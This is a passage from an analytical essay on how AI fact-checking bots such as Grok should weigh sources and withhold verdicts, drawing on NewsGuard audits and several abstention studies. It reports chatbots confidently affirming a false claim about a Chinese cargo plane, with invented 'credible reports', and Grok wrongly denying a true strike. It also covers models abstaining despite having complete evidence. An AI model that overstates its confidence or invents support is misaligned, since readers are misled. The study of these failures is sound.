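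Giving unknown accounts less weight would hurt eyewitnesses most, because someone who films a collapsing bridge may have a new account with no record. If xAI responded to campaigns by cutting the weight of an unknown account from 1.5 to 1.1, blocking the 95% verdict would take eight fabricated origins instead of two. But raising a true claim from 20% to 90% would take 38 independent eyewitnesses instead of nine, and most local events never have 38 people posting about them. The bot would end up waiting for the press, which in Minab took hours to report the strike and longer to confirm it.

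The objection holds for weights that depend only on who is speaking, but it is weaker if the bot also examines what they posted. A photo that shows an identifiable building from a new angle is evidence whoever took it, once the bot has checked the location and looked for older copies. If each such photo multiplies the odds by four, three independent ones raise the probability from 20% to 94%, even if all three photographers joined X that morning. Lack of a record is a reason to give someone's unsupported word little weight, but it isn't evidence that they are lying, so an unknown account's report should never lower the bot's estimate that a claim is true.

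Records of a source's reliability should be specific about what it got right and wrong. Iranian state media were right that a missile had hit the school in Minab, but their death toll later needed correcting, so a single reliability score would have misjudged one of the two claims. Naming the source in the reply also lets readers judge it for themselves, which they can't do when the chatbot bases its verdict on a hidden weighting.

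xAI could measure how much harm its weights do to eyewitnesses. It would take claims that later proved true, separate those that ordinary users posted first from those that news outlets reported first, and compare how often Grok had wrongly denied each kind. Repeating the comparison by language and by political party would show whose true reports the weights were suppressing.

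## NewsGuard's audits: what changed when chatbots stopped declining

In August 2024, ten leading chatbots gave no verdict on 31% of NewsGuard's questions about false claims. A year later they answered every question, and the share of answers that repeated the falsehood had risen from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) links both changes to live web search. According to NewsGuard, chatbots stopped declining once they could look up the news, but they often treated unreliable sources as credible.

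The headline omits that correct answers also rose from 51% to 65%. The results varied so much from month to month that comparing two other months can reverse the finding.

### How NewsGuard scores an answer

For each audit, NewsGuard picks ten false claims that are spreading online and writes three prompts about each. According to the method described in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, one prompt asks about the claim neutrally and another assumes it is true and asks for details. The third imitates someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Ten chatbots therefore give 300 answers, and eleven give 330. NewsGuard's analysts sort the answers into three categories:

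- **Debunk:** the chatbot refutes the claim or identifies it as misinformation.
- **Non-response:** the chatbot doesn't refute the claim and says, for example, that it lacks the context to judge.
- **False information:** the chatbot repeats the claim, either with authority or with only a caveat urging caution.

A non-response is close to a public bot withholding its verdict. The audits have no separate category for hedged answers, and "probably true, but unconfirmed" would count as false information. The 35% may therefore include some answers that expressed doubt.

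### Was the older pattern better?

Between the two August audits, the chatbots' coverage rose from 69% to 100%, while their selective accuracy, the share of verdicts that were right, fell from 74% to 65%. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than a non-response.

If a non-response does 1 unit of harm, a false answer F units and a debunk none, then under the decision rule from the first section, the average harm per answer was 0.18F + 0.31 in August 2024 and 0.35F in August 2025. The 2024 pattern was less harmful if a false answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a non-response (0.31 ÷ 0.17).

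| Harm of a false answer (non-response = 1) | Average harm, August 2024 | Average harm, August 2025 | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 2025 |
| 1.8 | 0.63 | 0.63 | About equal |
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.75 | 2024 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 3.50 | 2024 |

The top row matches NewsGuard's "fail rate", which counts non-responses and false answers equally as failures. By that measure the chatbots improved, from 49% to 35%. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged this in the text of its press release but wrote in the subheading that the average fail rate had doubled.

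A threshold of 1.8 is low for public replies. In the invented examples, a wrong affirmation was five times as harmful as a hedge for the bridge and ten times as harmful for the war footage. On either assumption, the cautious chatbots of 2024 did less harm. NewsGuard did not calculate this threshold, which comes from simple arithmetic on the published percentages and assumes that the claims and chatbots were comparable in both years.

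### The months between the two Augusts

The monthly results cast doubt on that assumption. The table rounds them to whole percentages, so some rows don't add up to exactly 100%.

| Audit | False information | Non-response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% |
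| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Comparing July 2024 with July 2025 gives the opposite result from comparing the two Augusts. False answers fell by 10 points, non-responses fell by 24 and debunks rose by 34, so the newer chatbots did better for any value of F. Comparing August 2025 with September 2024 instead of August 2024 lowers the threshold from 1.8 to 1.2.

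False answers and non-responses don't trade off one for one. Between August and September 2024, non-responses fell by about 11 points while false answers stayed at 18%, so debunks rose by about 11 points. In December, non-responses and false answers both rose. Across the eleven audits, false answers rose by only about 0.2 points for each one-point fall in non-responses. Without the two August audits, months with more non-responses also had slightly more false answers.

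The choice of claims probably explains much of this variation. Each claim supplies a tenth of the answers, so replacing one that draws no false answers with one that draws only false answers would raise the false rate by ten percentage points. NewsGuard reported a combined fail rate of 24% for its May 2025 audit, which used only claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Because that was a different test, its result can't be used as the May figure between those for April and June.

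Results for individual chatbots also complicate the explanation. The Decoder reported that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated 46.67% of them a year later, or 14 of its 30 answers. Perplexity hadn't declined any questions in 2024, yet those 14 answers account for more than a quarter of the overall increase. Claude's false rate stayed at 10%, so if it declined fewer questions, the net result must have been more debunks. The scores published for the other eight chatbots imply that Grok and You.com's assistant had an average false rate of about a third.

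Web search wasn't the only change. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that AI companies had also updated their chatbots to answer more prompts instead of declining. A chatbot that searches the web and finds nothing reliable can still say that it doesn't know. NewsGuard's audits can't separate the effect of searching from the effect of companies' decisions to have their chatbots answer anyway.

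In 2026 NewsGuard began publishing the audit quarterly. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) puts the false rate for eleven chatbots at more than 28%, but its public summary omits how often they debunked claims or declined to answer. The summary of *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) gives no rates. January's false rate was lower than August 2025's, but the summary doesn't show whether chatbots were debunking more claims or had started declining again.

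### When false claims arrive before the corrections

NewsGuard offers a better explanation for some of the monthly differences, which is that chatbots could find more reliable reporting in some months than in others. It attributed the improvement in September 2024 to prominent claims that had already been widely debunked. In June 2025, Israel and Iran went to war and two Minnesota lawmakers were shot, and fact-checkers couldn't keep up with the news. July was quieter, and the false rate fell from 28% to 20%. NewsGuard didn't test this explanation, for example by asking chatbots about the same claim every few hours, but the explanation fits the pattern better than web search does.

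One claim from June was that China had secretly flown a military cargo plane into Iran. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, traced it to screenshots from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 showing a plane icon above Iran. The flights belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline. Flight histories showed that none had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace, and both the airline and Flightradar24 denied the story.

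Six days after the claim first appeared, six of the eleven chatbots repeated it as fact. Grok and Perplexity's bot had also affirmed it in public replies on X. Perplexity's bot wrote that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the landing, and Grok said the flight suggested a secretive operation, probably involving military equipment or sanctioned goods.

The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had both published the story, so a bot that relied on established outlets could easily have got this wrong. It needed to check the flight numbers instead of counting reports. If it couldn't do that, a suitable public reply would have been:

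> "Some news outlets are reporting this based on flight-tracking screenshots. I can't confirm that any of these planes entered Iran. The flight history would show where they landed."

NewsGuard would have scored that as a non-response at best. It counts non-responses as failures because AI developers increasingly want to give accurate answers about the news, and it calls a chatbot that avoids such questions "an incomplete product". That is fair when the evidence is easy to find. But NewsGuard's analysts established some of the facts by emailing Flightradar24, which a bot replying within a minute can't do. The bot may therefore need to withhold its verdict even on a claim that a reporter can prove false.

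### Hostile prompts and failed replications

Critics object that NewsGuard's leading and malicious prompts are designed to produce falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies that this is deliberate, because some real users have an agenda and others use chatbots to make propaganda.

That reply works well for leading prompts, which are common on X, where the questioned post often asserts the false claim before anyone tags the bot. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an independent test by Stanford HAI, also found that chatbots handle false assumptions badly. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary multiple-choice questions about the day's news. When the researchers added one false detail to each question, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions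 correctly, so a model can flag a false detail and still give the wrong answer.

The malicious prompts, which make up a third of the test, are less relevant to public fact-checking because someone who asks for a propaganda article isn't asking whether the story is true. If chatbots had obeyed every malicious prompt and debunked the claim in response to all the others, the false rate would have been 33%, close to the reported 35%. That extreme is unlikely, but we would need separate rates for the three prompt styles to know how often an honest question gets a false answer.

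Other researchers have struggled to reproduce NewsGuard's results. Its March 2025 audit of Pravda network claims found that chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33.55% of the time (infoDOCKET, *Russian Disinformation Floods AI Chatbots, Study Finds*, 2025). Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025) criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or coding scheme, and said it had confused repeating a false claim with flagging one as disinformation. When they put 13 prompts, five of them NewsGuard's, to four chatbots on 22 April 2025, only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim.

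NewsGuard replies that it tests claims in the month they spread, and that chatbots improve once debunks appear online. This could explain part of the difference, since the second test came more than a month later. It would also help explain an informal retest that the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published in November, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's prompts and linked to fact-checks. The earlier test is more relevant to a bot that answers in the first hour. But if NewsGuard is right, its original scores are hard to check. NewsGuard gives researchers newer claims and prompts on request, so they can test today's chatbots but can't recheck the answers it scored at the time.

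### No true claims, and a product to sell

A more serious limitation is that the audit, like NewsGuard's test with NPR, uses only false claims, so an error like Grok's denial of the Minab strike could never count against a chatbot. The threshold of 1.8 also leaves out any true claims that chatbots began to deny when they stopped declining. On its list of reports, NewsGuard describes a separate audit in which AI image detectors often declared authentic content fake, and suggests that this error may be more concerning than missing a fake. NewsGuard could measure both errors by adding ten surprising but true claims to each chatbot audit.

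NewsGuard also has a financial interest in the results. It sells data for training AI models and limiting their errors, and it tests chatbots for AI companies using methods similar to those in its public audits. Its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (December 2025) promotes data filters as a remedy. This doesn't show that its analysts miscounted, but it is a reason to want outsiders to score the same answers, especially where it is hard to tell a cautious reply from a falsehood with caveats.

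The cargo plane story also shows the limits of NewsGuard's products. NewsGuard gave News.com.au a trust score of 100 out of 100 and The Telegraph 75, so a bot using those ratings might have become more confident in the false story. NewsGuard's catalog of false claims would have helped only after someone had checked the flights and added the claim.

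## Fact-checking systems built to answer "uncertain"

NewsGuard scores every non-response as a failure, but some researchers have built fact-checking systems on the assumption that "uncertain" is sometimes the correct answer. They have also tested whether the systems give that answer for the right claims. It is easy to get a model to say "uncertain", but in these tests models often said it when they had complete evidence and often gave a verdict when evidence was missing.

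### Measuring a system that can abstain

Take n claims whose answers are known. The system gives a verdict on some of them and answers "uncertain" on the rest. Three measures describe the result:

- Coverage = verdicts given ÷ n
- Selective accuracy = correct verdicts ÷ verdicts given
- Standard accuracy = correct verdicts ÷ n

Standard accuracy counts every "uncertain" as a mistake. Selective accuracy leaves those answers out, so a system could score 100% by answering one easy claim correctly and declining the rest. Selective accuracy therefore means little unless it is reported with coverage, the share of claims the system answered.

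The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups the answers into bins by stated confidence:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a bot is 90% confident on 50 claims and gets 40 right, and is 60% confident on another 50 and gets 30 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.10 in the first bin and matches it in the second, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

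### Yang's agent and its 95 claims

Yang built a system called Evidence Chain Evaluation on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model has up to eight rounds to search the web, search academic papers or run code. It then returns "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain", along with a confidence score, a short explanation and a grade for its best source. The top grade is for direct checks by running code. Academic papers come next, followed by official documents and books, then web pages, news and forums, and finally the model's own memory.

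Yang tested the agent on 95 claims about subjects such as science, history, medicine and common misconceptions. The table compares the agent with the same model working from memory and with a version that searched the web but had to choose true or false.

| System | Right | Wrong | Uncertain | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 from memory | 92 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 96.8% |
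| Web search, forced answer | 93 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 97.9% |
| Evidence Chain Evaluation | 87 | 2 | 6 | 93.7% | 97.8% |

Yang's system abstained six times and made two errors, as many as the forced-answer system. If an error does ten times the harm of a hedge, Yang's system did 26 units of harm and the forced-answer system did 20. Counting errors as more harmful wouldn't close that gap, because both systems made the same number.

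Abstaining may still have prevented some mistakes. The forced-answer system made only two errors, so it answered at least four of the six withheld claims correctly. If both errors were among those six, abstaining avoided them, but Yang's agent made two new errors on claims that the forced-answer system got right. The published totals don't show whether this happened.

Five of the agent's six abstentions rested on web pages, news or forums, which Yang takes as a sign that the agent withheld its verdict where the evidence was weak. But the agent gave the evidence for most of the 95 claims that same grade, so most abstentions would probably have been in that group even if evidence quality had no effect on when it abstained. Three of the six claims were true and three were false, so "uncertain" was not just a softer way of saying "false".

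Yang's agent also had the worst calibration error, 0.051 compared with 0.010 for the forced-answer system, but the comparison is unfair because the calculation counts "uncertain" as a wrong answer given with whatever confidence the model stated. If the model was 60% confident in each of its six "uncertain" answers, and these were the only answers in their calibration bin, they would add 6/95 × 0.6, or about 0.04, which is most of the gap.

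The benchmark is too small and too easy to settle whether abstaining is worthwhile. Two errors in 89 verdicts are consistent with a true error rate from about 0.3% to 8%. GPT-5.4 got 92 of the claims right without looking anything up, so searching could hardly improve its score. The test does show that a model can answer "uncertain" sparingly, as it did here on 6% of claims.

### Testing whether the evidence is sufficient

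Yang's agent gathers the evidence and also assesses whether there is enough of it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a separate model for that assessment. They studied systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model along with a question. By their definition, the documents are sufficient if they support some plausible answer and insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

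For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the documents also show that he took the train from Paris to Marseille, they are sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, correctly judged whether the documents were sufficient in 93% of 115 cases that people had labelled.

The checking model doesn't need to know the correct answer, so a bot could run the test before posting. But for the same reason, false documents can pass. For example, five posts that copy one invented report of a bridge collapse contain a plausible answer to "did the bridge collapse?", so a fact-checking bot would still need to count how many independent sources the posts came from.

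The largest models in the study, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered well when the documents were sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they weren't. Retrieval also made the models more likely to answer. Claude declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is welcome, because the documents answered some of the questions, but having any documents may also have made the models too confident.

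Joren and colleagues advise against making a model abstain every time the documents are insufficient, because the models they tested still answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly. The models had often learned the answer in training, and they could guess on yes-or-no questions. Neither is a good reason for a bot to answer a question about breaking news, because its training data can't include an event that happened this morning, and a correct guess gives readers no evidence to check.

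The researchers instead used a simple statistical model to combine the sufficiency test with the model's own estimate that its answer was right. The system answered only when the combined score was high enough. When Gemini answered about 70% of one set of questions, its accuracy on those it answered was more than 5 points higher than with confidence alone. For Google's smaller Gemma model, the sufficiency test added more than 10 points on that set when the model answered only a small share of the questions, and nothing on a harder set. These were 2024 models, so the exact gains are dated.

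### Missing evidence and misread evidence

When a system wrongly answers "not enough information", it may have failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced the evidence through each step to distinguish these two failures. They used a small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, to judge 293 claims. Of these, 193 came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two datasets based on Wikipedia, and 100 came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had examined.

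The researchers first made searching almost trivial by giving the system small collections built from the annotators' own evidence. One search then returned the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, including 33 for which the model had the complete evidence.

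In 15 of the 33 cases, the model abstained. In the other 18, it gave a verdict, but automatic checks replaced it with "not enough information". One check required the verdict to match the model's reading of the passages. It blocked a verdict on the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions, because the model had correctly reasoned that the claim was false but then entered "supported". Another check looked for proof of who had said what whenever a claim contained a reporting verb. It blocked a verdict on the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" because the software mistook "states" for a verb.

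On AVeriTeC, the checks lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% that a system could get by answering "refuted" every time. But accuracy counts a wrong verdict and an unneeded hedge as equally bad, so a less accurate system can still do less harm. Across all 293 claims, the two checks described above replaced ten correct verdicts and nine wrong ones with hedges. If a hedge does 1 unit of harm and an error does F units, the checks added 10 units of harm and prevented 9 × (F − 1). They were worth having if an error does more than about 2.1 times the harm of a hedge, although the trigger on "states" is a bug.

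The researchers then gave the system far more to search, about 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and the archived web pages collected for each AVeriTeC claim.

| Result with one search | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER accuracy | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 accuracy | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC accuracy | 65.0% | 36.0% |
| Wikipedia claims with a settled answer, judged correctly | 101 of 128 | 101 of 128 |
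| Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", judged correctly | 49 of 65 | 14 of 65 |

On the Wikipedia claims, nearly all the loss from using the larger collection came from the 65 claims on which the model should have abstained. Performance on claims that had an answer did not fall overall. The small collections contained nothing about the subject of 39 of the 65 claims, so abstaining was easy. The whole of Wikipedia nearly always contains something related, which the model used to reach a verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages supported those verdicts, so a few may be right and the labels wrong.

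A search of X resembles a search of the larger collection. It will return something about almost any rumor, so a bot that abstains only when its search finds nothing will almost never abstain.

More elaborate searching didn't recover the loss. An agent that chose its own searches made eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of one. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, it was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search, a difference that could be due to chance. I expect extra searching would help more on X if it checked where a video came from, but this experiment didn't test that.

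### Taking the evidence away

A companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), prepared two packets of text for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. One contained the annotators' evidence mixed with passages written for other claims on similar topics. The other deliberately left out the annotators' evidence and contained only the passages for other claims, so a model that read it should normally have abstained.

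| | Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| With the evidence: verdicts given | 203 | 146 |
| Of those, correct | 153 (75%) | 118 (81%) |
| With the evidence: "not enough information" | 93 | 151 |
| Without the evidence: verdicts given | 43 | 21 |
| Of those, matching the annotators | 27 | 17 |

Without the intended evidence, the two models still gave verdicts on 14% and 7% of the claims. These percentages are not error rates, because most of the verdicts matched the annotators'. The models probably relied on what they learned in training or found something relevant in the other passages.

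With the evidence, the smaller model had higher standard accuracy, with 186 correct answers to the larger model's 156, but it also gave 50 wrong verdicts to the larger model's 28. Under the same harm weights as before, and leaving out a few failed replies, the total harm was 50F + 93 for the smaller model and 28F + 151 for the larger one. The larger model is therefore the better choice if an error does more than about 2.6 times the harm of a hedge, despite its lower accuracy.

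The larger model was sometimes too cautious. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the prison sentences but didn't name the men, and the model didn't confirm the claim. A bot could confirm what happened and add that it hadn't verified the names.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tried requiring models to support any finding with a quotation that another model had to approve. Without the evidence, two versions of this procedure still issued 38 and 25 verdicts. One of them refuted "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" by quoting a real passage from an unrelated news story about a prank website called React 365. Similarly, requiring Grok to link to a source would stop it from inventing one but would not ensure that the source is about the claim.

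Joren and colleagues found that large models answered too readily, but in the study by Pavlíček's team the larger model was more cautious. Model size evidently doesn't reliably predict whether a system will abstain. The instructions also matter, and Pavlíček's team wrote theirs while working with the smaller model.

### The two hardest AVeriTeC answers

AVeriTeC has four possible answers: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in the second round of its shared task, where research groups compete, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on either of the last two answers, which are the ones a cautious public bot would need most.

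The companion study found the same weakness even when it supplied the annotators' evidence. Of 45 claims labelled "conflicting", the smaller Qwen model identified seven and the larger model identified one. None of the six tested versions of the quotation procedure identified any.

The makeup of the dataset may discourage systems from learning these answers. About three in five AVeriTeC claims are refuted. In the sample of 100 used for the error-tracing study, only seven lacked evidence and six were conflicting, so a system that never uses either answer loses very little. The conflicting category also includes cherry-picked claims, which can be accurate and still mislead. The bot may need to hedge when sources contradict each other, but it can say firmly that a cherry-picked claim is misleading.

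### Disagreement alone is no reason to withhold

In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that refusing to answer whenever sources disagree is no better than ignoring the disagreement. In their method, the model judges each document, decides how the documents relate to one another using five kinds of relationship, and only then answers or refuses. The examples and replies in the table are invented.

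| Relationship | Bridge example | What a bot could do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Two reporters at the river describe the collapse | Give the verdict |
| Complementary information | One report gives the time, another the number of cars | Combine them |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Engineers disagree about the cause | Confirm the collapse and report both views of the cause |
| Outdated information | A report from 6 a.m. has the bridge open, and one from 8 a.m. has it down | Use the later report and say when things changed |
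| Misinformation | A forged notice says the bridge is standing | Call the notice a forgery and give the verdict |

None of these requires the bot to withhold everything it knows. It should withhold a verdict only if the evidence left after it sorts out the disagreement can't support one. This also makes it harder to block a true verdict by manufacturing a dispute, provided the bot recognizes the planted posts.

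Mishra and colleagues trained four open models on worked examples of this reasoning and tested them on 736 new questions, of which 128 called for a refusal. They scored refusals with F1, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were needed) and recall (the share of needed refusals that the model made):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Before training, no model scored above 0.429 with any of the three sets of instructions, but after training every model scored at least 0.826. The trained models also kept their scores when the researchers cut the instructions from 1,965 words to 40, while the untrained models fell to 0.031 or lower. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt helped the untrained models only partly, as they made between 32 and 85 of the 128 needed refusals, depending on the model.

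These are large gains, but the test may have favored the trained models. The refusal questions in the training set and the test draw on the same earlier dataset, Trust-Align, so the models may have learned to recognize its style. Only 37 test questions involved misinformation, the relationship that matters most during a coordinated campaign. Training mainly taught the models when to refuse, and did not consistently improve how often they stated the correct answer when one existed.

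### Supplying fact-checkers' conclusions

The studies so far mostly test how a model uses the evidence it is given. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps to give models better evidence. They gave 15 models political claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet, had rated on its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The main comparison used 6,137 claims. The researchers calculated F1 for each rating and averaged the six, so that rare ratings counted as much as common ones.

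The standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 when answering from memory. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did only slightly better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models, which rarely cited anything they had found. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90. The summaries raised the models' scores by 233% on average.

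Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the first six results 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding the matching claim and copying its rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can reason well once they have the right information, but this test can't distinguish reasoning from copying. To do that, they would have to rerun the test without the verdicts. The gain from web search has a similar explanation, since GPT-4o's search version linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers.

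Copying a sound fact-check is fine for a bot on X. The study strongly supports giving Grok a database of published fact-checks, which would help with recycled rumors but not with new claims in the hour before anyone has published a fact-check. The models could also answer "not enough information", but PolitiFact has no equivalent rating, so the scores don't measure whether the models abstained at the right times.

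### What the systems were reading

None of these tests used live social-media posts as evidence. Yang's agent searched the live web, including news sites and forums, but had no tool for searching a platform such as X. DeVerna's search models also used the live web, though mostly for claims that fact-checkers had settled long before. Mishra's team used a fixed set of saved web pages. Joren's team used standard question-answering datasets, and both of Pavlíček's studies used stored documents.

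The writers of Wikipedia pages and archived articles, unlike those of early posts, seldom copy one another within minutes, and few of them are trying to mislead a bot. A system that abstains well on stored documents may therefore be much too confident when it reads twenty posts that all repeat one source. The selective accuracy figures in this section should not be used to predict how often Grok would be right about breaking news.

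### Where to make the decision

A system can decide to withhold a verdict in at least four places.

| Place | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | Yang's agent withheld six verdicts but made as many errors as its rival | The standard of proof is hidden and varies with the model and its instructions |
| A confidence threshold | Joren and colleagues could trade coverage for accuracy by moving it | It fails if the confidence is wrong |
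| A separate sufficiency check | It improved on confidence alone for most of their models and questions | False documents can pass |
| Training | Mishra and colleagues taught models to refuse by example | The examples may not resemble early posts on X |

Letting the model decide when to answer "uncertain" is the easiest method to use but the hardest to control. The decision rule in the first section needs different thresholds for "true" and "false", and higher ones for accusations against named people. If the model just answers "uncertain", xAI has no number to adjust. xAI could adjust a confidence threshold instead, with confidence measured by the model's own estimate or by checking whether repeated answers agree.

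A public bot should run a sufficiency check first, then apply the threshold. The check would prevent a verdict when the bot has found only related material that doesn't answer the question, which is the case the Wikipedia experiment got wrong. The threshold would catch cases where the evidence seems to answer the question but comes from a doubtful source.

Training could make both steps more reliable by changing what earns a reward. Suppose a model gains 1 point for a correct verdict, gets 0 for "uncertain" and loses c points for a wrong one. If its chance of being right is p, its expected score for giving a verdict is p − (1 − p)c, so it should give one only when p is above c/(1 + c).

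With no penalty for wrong answers (c = 0), the model should always guess. Standard accuracy is scored this way, so a company that trains or selects models by accuracy alone will tend to favor guessing. With c = 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The same threshold applies when an error is ten times as harmful as a hedge.

Joren's team and Mishra's team both trained models to imitate examples of abstaining, without such a penalty. Joren's team replaced some answers in the training data with "I don't know". One of their models, Mistral, abstained more but gave fewer correct answers, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Mishra's examples worked better, possibly because they also showed the reasoning behind each refusal. When Mishra's team left that reasoning out for two of the models, both did worse under the shortest instructions.

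Even a well-chosen penalty would give the model one threshold for every subject. A model trained with c = 9 would withhold a verdict it is 85% confident in, whether the claim is a celebrity rumor or an evacuation order, although people waiting to leave their homes may need that answer. The final threshold should therefore stay outside the model, where xAI can change it for each kind of claim.

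## What readers do with an unsure or mistaken verdict

The thresholds so far depend on h, the harm that a hedge does, and every example has used an invented figure for it. The real figure depends on how readers react. A hedge does little harm if they take "I can't verify this" as a reason to wait, but it does some of the harm of a wrong affirmation if they take it as a sign that the story may well be true. Researchers have found both reactions in experiments, and a third in which readers start to doubt true claims.

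### ChatGPT's answers to 40 headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each of 40 real headlines about American politics was likely to be true. Half of the headlines were true, and equal numbers favored Democrats and Republicans.

| | ChatGPT: true | ChatGPT: false | ChatGPT: unsure |
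|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

The researchers then showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Each half had four groups. A control group saw only the headlines, a second group also saw ChatGPT's answers, a third could click to reveal those answers, and a fourth also saw fact-checks written by people.

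The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Seeing ChatGPT's answers lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and having the option to see them barely changed it. The human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points. They also raised discernment in sharing by 9.0 points, while ChatGPT's answers made almost no difference.

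ChatGPT's effect on readers depended on its verdict. When it labeled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 18.7). When it gave an unsure verdict on a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points (1.7 to 16.4) and willingness to share it rose by 9.8 points. People also became 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled true, which was the one clear benefit.

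Some of these results come from ChatGPT 3.5, which is now a very old model. It answered in March 2023 without searching the web, and it identified only three of the 20 true headlines as true. It could hardly have helped people believe the other 17, so the study is poor evidence that today's chatbots can't improve discernment. The comparison with human fact-checks was also unequal. Those fact-checks were always right, opened with a flat verdict and described the publisher's reputation, and the researchers tested them a year after the other conditions.

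The results about readers may last longer, because they concern how people respond to an answer. The evidence on wrong denials is fairly good, although it comes from only four headlines. The evidence on hedges is much weaker because ChatGPT gave unsure answers to only two of the false headlines, so something odd about either answer could explain the result. Its unsure answers also often began with "It is possible that" before stating that it had no information. A reader could easily take that opening as mild support for the claim, and a differently worded hedge might not have raised belief.

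Among people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, those who looked were 29 points more likely to believe the false headlines that it had correctly called false. They may have looked up headlines they already believed, so this doesn't show that correct denials backfire. The same selection affects people who tag Grok, but bystanders on X see its reply without asking. The group that had to see ChatGPT's answers is therefore better evidence of how bystanders would respond.

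### When "unverifiable" lowers trust

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, tested a much better fact-checker. They gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and told it to begin each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", then give a short explanation and at least three sources. It judged between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the version of the bot and whether the headlines were true.

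Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, asked the chatbot about each one, and then rated the headline again. The table gives the average change in trust.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
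| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 | −0.78 | −0.85 |

A wrong denial lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct affirmation raised it. Wrong affirmations of false headlines had a smaller effect, perhaps because people were already more suspicious of those headlines.

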